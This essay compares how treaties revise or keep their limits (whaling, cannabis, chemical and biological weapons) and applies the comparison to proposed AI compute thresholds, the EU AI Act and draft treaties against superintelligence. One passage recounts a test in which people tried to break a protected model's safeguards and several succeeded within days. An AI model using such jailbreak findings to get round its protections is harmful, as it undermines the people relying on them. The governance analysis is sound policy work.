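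The Commission's member governments negotiated over the inspection scheme for twelve years. They disagreed about how many ships should carry international observers, who should pay, whether to trace whale meat through DNA registers, and whether to collect data on how the animals died. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would end the ban on a fixed date and at first limit commercial whaling to national waters, perhaps for five years. Some governments objected to linking agreement on inspection to lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed its own rules, which would have lifted the ban, and lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast. A year later the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no more formal talks.

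Meanwhile the members kept renewing the tables of limits. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) records that the members kept the zero limits and updated the dates at their 1998 meeting.

Some countries hunted whales despite the ban. Norway had objected to it in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006 and Japan in 2019, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Japan had dropped its objection in the 1980s under American pressure and hunted instead under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan made a last proposal in 2018, lost by 27 votes to 41, and left the Commission the next year. It now hunts in its own waters, where the government authorised up to 412 whales for 2026. Norway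 and Japan both say they use the committee's method to set their quotas, but they do so without the international inspection that was supposed to come with it.

The Commission is still deadlocked. Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that, at the 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, supporters of a resolution intended to help revive commercial whaling withdrew it on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, four votes short of a three-quarters majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

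### The case for keeping the ban

The demand for inspection had a sound basis, even if it also served to delay. In 1993 Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed far more whales than they had reported, and later research put the difference at nearly 180,000. The committee's method relies on catch records, so false records would have produced wrong limits.

The stock numbers were also less settled than the whaling countries claimed. The committee estimated that there were about 720,000 Antarctic minke whales in the late 1980s, and the old limit of 7,072 would have been about 1% of that. Its estimate for 1992 to 2004 was about 515,000. Scientists still don't know how much of the difference was a real decline. Many stocks of larger whales remained so depleted that the procedure would have set their limits at zero anyway.

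But the main defence is that some governments no longer cared much about stock numbers. The British government calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, and WAMC reports that Icelandic authorities have found that harpooned whales can take up to two hours to die. A government that opposes whaling on these grounds has no reason to change its vote when a survey finds more whales. The lock-in claim assumes that a rule's supporters still have the aims they had when they adopted it, but here many supporters had changed their aims, as governments are entitled to do.

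The whaling countries had a fair complaint about how this happened. The 1946 convention aims to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop in an orderly way. Governments that had come to oppose all whaling did not renegotiate the convention, which would have required the whaling states' consent. Instead, they used the three-quarters rule to keep a measure the Commission had described as a pause. A state that had joined to manage hunting could only object, find a loophole or leave.

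Little money is at stake in the whaling ban, which is probably one reason it has lasted. WAMC puts Japan's consumption of whale meat at around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and roughly 5,000 tons now. The Icelandic government, which allowed the killing of 80 fin whales in 2026, plans a bill that could end the hunt permanently. Few governments would spend much diplomatic effort on an industry this small, so whaling is weak evidence of how long a limit would hold if its revision were blocked and the activity were worth a great deal.

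### Cannabis and the vote of 2020

States agreed on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1961. It sorts drugs into lists, called schedules, with different controls. Cannabis went into Schedule I, which carries the treaty's standard controls, and also into Schedule IV, alongside heroin. Schedule IV was for drugs without substantial medical benefits to offset their dangers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses drugs through its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 member states, votes on its recommendations. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can accept or refuse a recommendation but cannot write its own. This separates the experts from the decision, as the ozone treaty does, but it also means that the controls on a drug cannot change until WHO recommends it.

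WHO did not formally review cannabis until 2018, although evidence of medical use had been accumulating for decades. The United States had approved capsules of synthetic THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, in 1985, and Britain had approved a cannabis extract for multiple sclerosis in 2010. WHO's committee concluded that cannabis was not particularly liable to produce ill effects like those of the other drugs in Schedule IV, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis* (2020).

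WHO sent the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs eight recommendations on cannabis in January 2019. The Commission's members postponed the vote twice and held a series of meetings that over 600 experts from more than 100 countries attended, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). The members voted on 2 December 2020. The results appear in *Commission on Narcotic Drugs decisions taken at its reconvened sixty-third session* (2021).

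| WHO proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
| Move THC into Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Refused |
| Remove extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Refused |
| Exempt cannabidiol products with up to 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Refused |
| Put certain THC medicines in the lighter Schedule III | – | – | – | Refused by consensus |

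The first proposal passed 27–25, so one switched vote would have produced a tie and kept cannabis in Schedule IV. It had been there for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. Cannabis also remains in Schedule I, so the change had little direct effect on what governments must do.

States that rejected a proposal were not always ignoring the evidence. European governments that voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV opposed the cannabidiol exemption partly because they thought the science did not support the 0.2% figure. The table is also a poor measure of how states viewed the evidence on any single point, because some proposals would have tightened one treaty's controls while loosening another's.

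Still, this is the clearest failure of the lock-in test so far. In the 2010s the same Commission added dozens of new synthetic drugs to its lists, usually a few months after WHO advised it to. But WHO waited more than half a century to review cannabis, and the Commission then took nearly two years to vote on it. Few governments wanted to look soft on drugs by requesting a review, and patients who might have gained from one had no standing to request it. By contrast, any American biologist could propose a change to the recombinant DNA rules by writing to NIH.

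Uruguay legalised the sale of cannabis for non-medical use in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018, without waiting for the treaty to be revised, although it limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites the view that breaking a rule can sometimes work as a safety valve. That may be true here, but the rule stays in place for the states that obey it.

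### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no standing body to review science. Its parties hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus. To judge what a new technique means for the treaty, a government has to rely mostly on its own scientists or on papers from other delegations.

The parties have had trouble changing this. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections after more than six years of talks, and the others dropped it. In 2016 the review conference could agree on little beyond holding annual meetings. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks included designing a way to review science. It came close to a deal in December 2024 but failed because it, too, needed consensus.

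The gap has done less damage than one might expect, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins by purpose. It covers any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a microbe made by gene editing falls under a ban that predates the technique. However, a purpose is hard to check without inspectors or a list of things to look for. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining.

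The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists, which the parties can update. These lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may check. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts advises the OPCW's director-general.

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had developed more toxic nerve agents, known as Novichoks (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). In 2012 the advisory board said it had too little information to comment on them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) reports that Western governments had known about the agents by the 1990s but did not raise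 them in the treaty talks, because they wanted to protect their sources and avoid publicising a new class of poison. The dispersal claim is about knowledge that nobody can collect, but these governments had collected the relevant knowledge and kept it secret.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. A woman in a nearby town later died after spraying the agent on her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle. The parties then moved quickly by treaty standards:

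1. In May 2018 the director-general asked the advisory board to review new nerve agents.
2. In October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, the strictest list. In November, Russia proposed five additions of its own, including compounds that the United States had studied during the Cold War.
3. In January 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the first proposal by consensus. In February it did not recommend Russia's.
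4. In April, Russia objected to the first proposal, which sent both to the annual conference of all the parties.
5. In September, Russia dropped the one item that OPCW staff had found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.
6. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

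This took 27 months from the attack, or 19 from the first proposal. Like the ozone treaty's adjustments, the changes bound every party without ratification. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) cites the procedure used, a short one for technical matters. If the Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a party objects, the conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

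The possibility of a vote seems to have mattered. Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the first insisted on separate votes, and Russia dropped its weakest item a few months later. The politics were also easier than in most cases. The new agents had no known peaceful use, so no industry stood to lose, and Russia got American compounds onto the list in return.

Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the revised list still omits one Novichok family and many related compounds. They add that governments did not have to declare sites they had dismantled before the change took effect, and that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where Soviet chemists had developed the agents. In August 2020, two months after the new list came into force, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok. Kelle calls the agreement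 a "temporary island of cooperation" in a treaty body otherwise split over compliance.

These changes all tightened the rules, so they are evidence about the forecast claim more than about lock-in. But the parties have also used the same short procedure to loosen a rule. In 1999 they let laboratories ship tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical testing, without the usual 30 days' notice, because the wait was holding up food safety tests.

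### What happens when the parties disagree

| Treaty | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides | Majority needed | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | Scientific committee of the Commission | Member governments | Three-quarters of votes cast | The zero limit stays |
| Single Convention on drugs | WHO's expert committee | Commission of 53 states | More than half of votes cast | The drug stays on its list |
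| Biological Weapons Convention | No standing body | Review conference | Consensus | Nothing changes; the general ban stays |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Scientific Advisory Board | Executive Council, then all parties if one objects | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | The list stays; the general ban covers unlisted chemicals |

In each case, the old rule stays in force when the parties disagree. If the rule had an expiry date, disagreement would often end it, because keeping it would require the same majority that changing it does now.

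Suppose a change needs a share q of the votes, and a share s of the voters want to keep a limit. A permanent limit survives if s is greater than 1 − q, because its opponents then fall short of q. A limit that expires survives only if s is at least q. When s falls between 1 − q and q, neither side has enough votes, so a permanent limit stays and an expiring one lapses. That range almost disappears under a simple majority rule. It runs from a third to two-thirds under a two-thirds rule, as in the ozone treaty, and from 25% to 75% under the whaling convention. Under consensus it covers every disagreement.

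In the 2005 whaling vote, 29 of the 52 governments that took a side (56%) opposed lifting the ban. If the ban had been due to expire that year, its supporters would have needed 39 votes to renew it and would have fallen ten short. Some abstainers might have voted for renewal, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Commercial whaling would then probably have become legal again, even though the governments, the evidence and the voting rule were the same.

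The Commission had used an expiry date for another rule. In 1979 it closed the Indian Ocean to commercial whaling for ten years. In 1989 the members extended the closure until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise" (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, 1989), and in 1992 they renewed it without an end date. Winning enough support for renewal twice gave the closure a legitimacy that the general ban never got. Critics of the ban have since been able to claim that it might not win a majority in a new vote, or at least not three-quarters of the members.

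The default mattered less in the cannabis case, because a simple majority could change the rule. The delay came because nobody put the question to a vote for decades, and an expiry date would have forced a vote.

### Koremenos on how long treaties should last

A treaty that does not mention its duration usually lasts indefinitely, and the law presumes that states may not withdraw from it. But the typical treaty has an end date, according to a random sample studied by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Over 80% of the economic agreements in the sample had one, as did just over half of the environmental agreements.

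Koremenos thinks states put end dates on agreements because they are uncertain. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that 60% of the 234 agreements in the sample dealt with matters where outside events could greatly change who gained, or nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. These agreements were more likely to have an end date. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, adds that states choose a limited term more often when they are averse to risk and less often when renegotiating is expensive.

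Koremenos's main example is coffee. Under a 1962 agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas that kept the price up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing, did not. An end date made a deal possible, since each side had to accept its share for only a few years. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that a short agreement can hold states to more than a permanent one, because they will accept heavy obligations if they know when those will end.

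She treats the end of the coffee quotas as a success, as if they ended because they were no longer needed. Growers might disagree, since the members could not agree on new quotas in 1989 and the price roughly halved over the next few years. A limit can end because it is no longer needed or because its parties have fallen out, and its end date does not show which.

A short term also doesn't help when the evidence takes longer than the term to arrive. In her earlier model, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, uncertainty makes states want to renegotiate, but noise (random variation in outcomes) makes them less inclined to, because they learn less about the agreement from experience. A whale stock growing at 3% a year gains about 16% in five years, but when the scientific committee estimated that there were 515,000 Antarctic minke whales, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about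 360,000 to 730,000. Members renewing the whaling ban every five years would therefore have learned very little between votes.

These are the main alternatives:

| Design | If the parties disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No end date, with a promised review | The limit stays | Whaling ban, 1982 |
| End date, with renewal by vote | The limit lapses | Indian Ocean closure, 1989 |
| A series of short agreements | Each side loses the benefits until they make a new deal | Coffee quotas, 1962–1989 |
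| A long first term, then one decision on the future | Unclear from the text | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 |
| Automatic tightening unless a vote stops it | The limit tightens | Ozone treaty, 1987 text |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, was to run for 25 years before its parties decided whether to extend it. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of that decision, about half of security treaties have a limited term, averaging five years. The United States had wanted a permanent treaty from the start, but by the 1990s its officials feared that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, would block one. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up their best means of pressing the others to disarm, because an end date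 gives bargaining power to the parties that would mind a lapse least.

The same problem would affect a limit on a dangerous technology. If an AI agreement had an expiry date, as some people propose, a government that wanted to be free of the limit could refuse every compromise and wait for it to expire. If the limit has no end date, its supporters can refuse to compromise, as they did over whaling. Helfer describes a similar trade-off for withdrawal clauses, which invite opportunism if too easy to use and may discourage states from joining, or lead them to cheat, if too hard.

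The whaling talks came close to a way around this problem. The chair's 2004 package would have ended the ban on a set date and replaced it with the scientific committee's catch limits and the inspection scheme. If members had then disagreed, a cautious limit that followed the survey data would have applied, instead of a permanent ban or unregulated hunting. Adopting that default would still have required three-quarters of the votes, which are easiest to get when a limit is new and neither side knows which outcome it will prefer.

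## Revision rules in proposed and existing AI limits

By early December 2026 the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, had not accepted any binding international limit on training AI models. The European Union had a law with a compute threshold that officials can change. Everything else was a proposal, a commitment to further talks, or a body that reports on evidence. No AI regime has a record of revising its rules, but we can compare what would happen under each design if governments disagreed about a change.

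### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

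Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a promise needs little revision because it concerns a use rather than a quantity, as does the ban on biological weapons. Guardrails on training would probably include numerical limits, and neither government has explained who would set or change them.

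Talks at the United Nations are at an earlier stage. In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention usually creates institutions first and leaves limits to later agreements, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone.

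At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted the framework in place within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit's organisers sought principles that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted governments to make agreement with its principles a condition of access to their markets, which would give a voluntary text something like the ozone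 treaty's trade rules.

Binding rules have been hard to reach even on the narrower question of autonomous weapons. Diplomats began discussing them at the UN in 2013, and their effort to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered another setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Governments in richer and poorer countries also disagree about which risks of AI matter most. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, favours a system centred on the UN and notes that China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

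### A panel with no limits to advise on

The UN already has a body that resembles the ozone treaty's assessment panels. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva that month and will hold the next in New York in 2027.

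Like the ozone panels, the AI panel has no power over rules. But the ozone treaty's parties have limits to adjust and must base adjustments on their panels' findings. Governments have no common AI limit to change and no deadline for deciding anything. If they adopted a limit, the panel could start advising on it fairly quickly, which would save the years that the ozone parties spent building their committees.

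The panel's evidence will also depend on who reports incidents. According to UN figures reported by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A panel that relied on such teams would know little about how AI goes wrong in most poor countries, much as the ozone treaty's refrigeration committee had no evidence about air conditioners in the Gulf.

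### How a compute threshold works

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A compute threshold applies once the total passes a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A developer can estimate the total before starting:

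operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on such thresholds. Its unit of hardware is the Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and at that rate 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or just over a week. The table extends the calculation to the draft's other thresholds and to the one in EU law.

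| Threshold | What it triggers | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and prior approval, in the draft treaty | 1 week |
| 10²³ FLOP | A ban on further training of existing models, in the draft treaty | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on training new models, in the draft treaty | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties for the developer, in EU law | 20 years |

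Sixteen chips is also the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the draft treaty. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A cheat who stayed within it would need at least two years for a prohibited run, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the amount of computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They propose limiting computation instead because developers know the amount in advance. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, European legislators reasoned similarly, noting that developers have to plan and reserve computing power before training starts.

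A limit on computation also needs rules for counting operations. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and a developer might argue that a less precise operation should count for less. Scher and colleagues propose calculating the total both as the equivalent number of standard-precision operations and as the raw number of operations, then using whichever is higher.

A compute threshold does not measure how people will use a model, as Jeffrey Depp objected. It also becomes a worse guide to ability as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. It therefore needs revising more than most limits do, and the rules for revising it matter more than the starting figure.

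### How the EU can move its threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, but the Act does not forbid any size of model.

The presumption can cover models that pose no systemic risk and miss models that do, and the law lets officials correct either error case by case. According to Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also impose the duties on a smaller model based on its number of users or access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).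 The recombinant DNA guidelines allowed a similar correction for individual clones.

The Commission must also amend the threshold itself when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a rule it writes under a power granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a new threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so a few governments cannot block a change on their own.

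Under the EU AI Act, a new threshold takes effect even if European governments disagree about it. Treaties usually keep the old rule in that case. The old catch limit stayed, for example, when whaling states and their opponents disagreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's short procedure is similar to the EU's, except that a single objection prevents automatic approval. As a safeguard, the EU's legislators gave the Commission the power to change the threshold in five-year terms, and either the Parliament or the Council can withdraw it.

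Article 51 leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. The Commission's stated aim is to keep identifying the most advanced models. If leading developers use more compute, officials might raise the threshold to avoid covering everyone else's models. But the article also mentions improvements in algorithms, which could be a reason to lower it because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Because the aim concerns which models are most advanced and not how dangerous they are, a threshold that served only that aim would not need to change if every developer's models became twice as risky.

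The Commission's online text of the article still gives 10²⁵. The law shows that 27 countries can let officials revise a technical threshold while keeping a veto over the result. But those countries share a parliament and a court, and no European government fears that another will use the rule to overtake it in AI. The stakes are also lower than under a ban, because a developer that exceeds the threshold must test and report but can still train its model.

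### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To prevent that outcome, their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

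Like the NIH committee in 1976, Scher and colleagues start with a strict limit and expect to correct it. They admit that their numbers are guesses that need further study. Their precedent for a cap below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

A council of the United States and China, with room to add members, would govern the agreement. Unlike an assessment panel, the technical body below it would inspect chips, examine the training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and test the finished models. Its staff would use the tests to judge whether the thresholds need changing, so the rule-makers would routinely receive evidence about permitted models.

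The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also limit anyone training a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a list of approved training methods. A developer with an unfamiliar idea would need official agreement before trying it at scale, whereas firms under the ozone treaty may use any chemical that the parties have not restricted. The dispersal claim is therefore a much stronger objection to the draft than it ever was to the ozone treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because a new method might be what makes a small training run dangerous.

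The Director-General, who heads the technical body, would propose changes to thresholds, and either council member could veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it by consensus. By comparison, the fastest adjustment to an ozone limit takes a little over a year.

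Suppose researchers find a way to use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that used to take 10²⁵. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³. Both governments must agree by 31 March to keep the lower limit. If either does not, the ban returns to 10²⁴ and anyone with approval can use the new method. The article does not settle whether the Director-General could then make the same change again. The two governments must also agree on who holds the post, so a dispute over the appointment could leave nobody to use the emergency power.

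Other parties would have little say. They would attend a review conference every three years and could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council members agreed on it. Unlike the developing countries in the ozone treaty, the other parties could not block a change together, and even the other nuclear powers would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI and because fewer governments can change the rules faster. Revision would be quick when the United States and China agreed, but Britain or India would be accepting whatever limits those two countries later chose.

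Leaving would be an impractical way to protest. The treaty has no end date, and a state could withdraw only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence after it left, it could still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

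### Which way disagreement pushes

The draft has several defaults, and they do not all favour the same side.

| Question | Who decides | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a threshold permanently | Technical body, subject to either government's veto | The old number stays |
| Lowering a threshold in an emergency | Director-General, for thirty days | The old, looser number returns |
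| Approving one run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Exempting a safe use, such as medical technology, from the ban | Technical body, subject to either government's veto | The ban applies |
| Amending the treaty, including its duration | Both governments | The ban continues |

The more cautious government gets its way on individual training runs, but the government that prefers the existing number gets its way on the thresholds, whatever that number now permits. The consensus rule does protect the limits against short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues say, but it makes a limit that has become too loose just as hard to change as one that has become too strict. If developers are getting more capability out of each operation, a deadlock over the number gradually favours the side that wants to build more powerful models.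 The draft separately bans research into better methods partly to prevent that.

The conditions for lifting the restrictions are also unclear. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify it: years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. But the article on duration contains none of these conditions. Even if all were met, either government could keep the ban in force by withholding its agreement. The whaling commission also had a method for lifting its ban, but its members never voted to use it.

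Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the draft soon, and they sketch stages that might lead up to it. An early stage has secure channels between American and Chinese officials, followed by advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles those secure channels, but neither government has publicly promised advance notice of training runs.

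### Finke on how a limit should end

In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, addresses the missing exit. He takes a compute limit like Scher and colleagues' as given and asks when the parties should raise it. He distinguishes relaxation conditions, for raising the limit, from termination conditions, for ending the agreement. Raising the limit far enough would amount to ending the agreement, so he expects a series of gradual increases.

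Finke looked for precedents in eight cases, covering nuclear arms, warships, missile defences, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties sets criteria for its own ending. They mainly set out how a state may leave when the treaty's purpose has not been achieved. This fits the history of the whaling ban, but the sample is small, and Finke chose it for its resemblance to AI. Outside arms control and the environment, governments have sometimes set conditions for lifting individual limits. Under the coffee agreement of 1976, for example, exporters' quotas were to be suspended when prices were high and restored when prices fell too low. Prices are easy to observe, though, and the danger of AI has no similar published daily measure.

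Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies are trying to satisfy it on paper or opponents are trying to block it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind.
- **Verifiability** is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent** is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

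He ranks them in that order, using ratings that are his own judgements rather than measurements. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it. A government that expected smaller gains would have less reason to care about lifting the limit at the right time.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
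|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

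Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, rates high on the criterion that Finke puts first. It is also the hardest to write as a rule. In a test he describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the test was opened to everyone, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had required only the first result, the parties would have raised the limit just before learning that the protection could be broken.

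He considers letting a council of experts decide instead. The experts might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit, but governments could reasonably weigh unemployment or military risks differently and might refuse to be bound by the estimate. The experts could also judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a model will not produce certain outputs. Their answers would be easier to check, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach.

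The condition about incidents looks easier to verify, but Finke's high rating for it seems generous. He cites the AI Risk Repository, which recorded 370 incidents in 2025, while the World Internet Conference uses an OECD monitor whose count rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The parties would have to agree on a definition of an incident before they could agree that incidents had stopped. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose, and that an absence of incidents under a limit is weak evidence of what would happen without one, a problem NIH also faced.

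### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions for relaxing the limit, because nobody can yet write good ones. The limit would apply from the start and last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on its proposal after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

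Finke's proposal draws on the Vienna Convention, but he would set a limit first and postpone the exit from it, whereas the ozone negotiators postponed the limits. Singapore's proposal seems closer to the ozone sequence. If AI develops as fast as Finke expects, his order is safer, because the parties would do their research while a limit was in force.

Finke's limit ends if the parties still disagree after five years, or seven if they extend, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft a government that opposes any change can keep the ban indefinitely. Finke assumes that 33 governments sign, NATO's 32 members and China. If all of them have to agree and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 0.98³³, or about 51%. Allies' decisions would not be independent, and fear of an unlimited race might persuade some governments to compromise, but a government that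 expected to win the race would have little to fear. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. This would reduce the risk of one refusal ending the limit, but it brings back the question of consent.

Finke notes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse after five years could spend that time preparing to train much larger models the day after it ended. They might buy chips and lobby their governments against an extension. CFC makers, by contrast, expected their limits to last.

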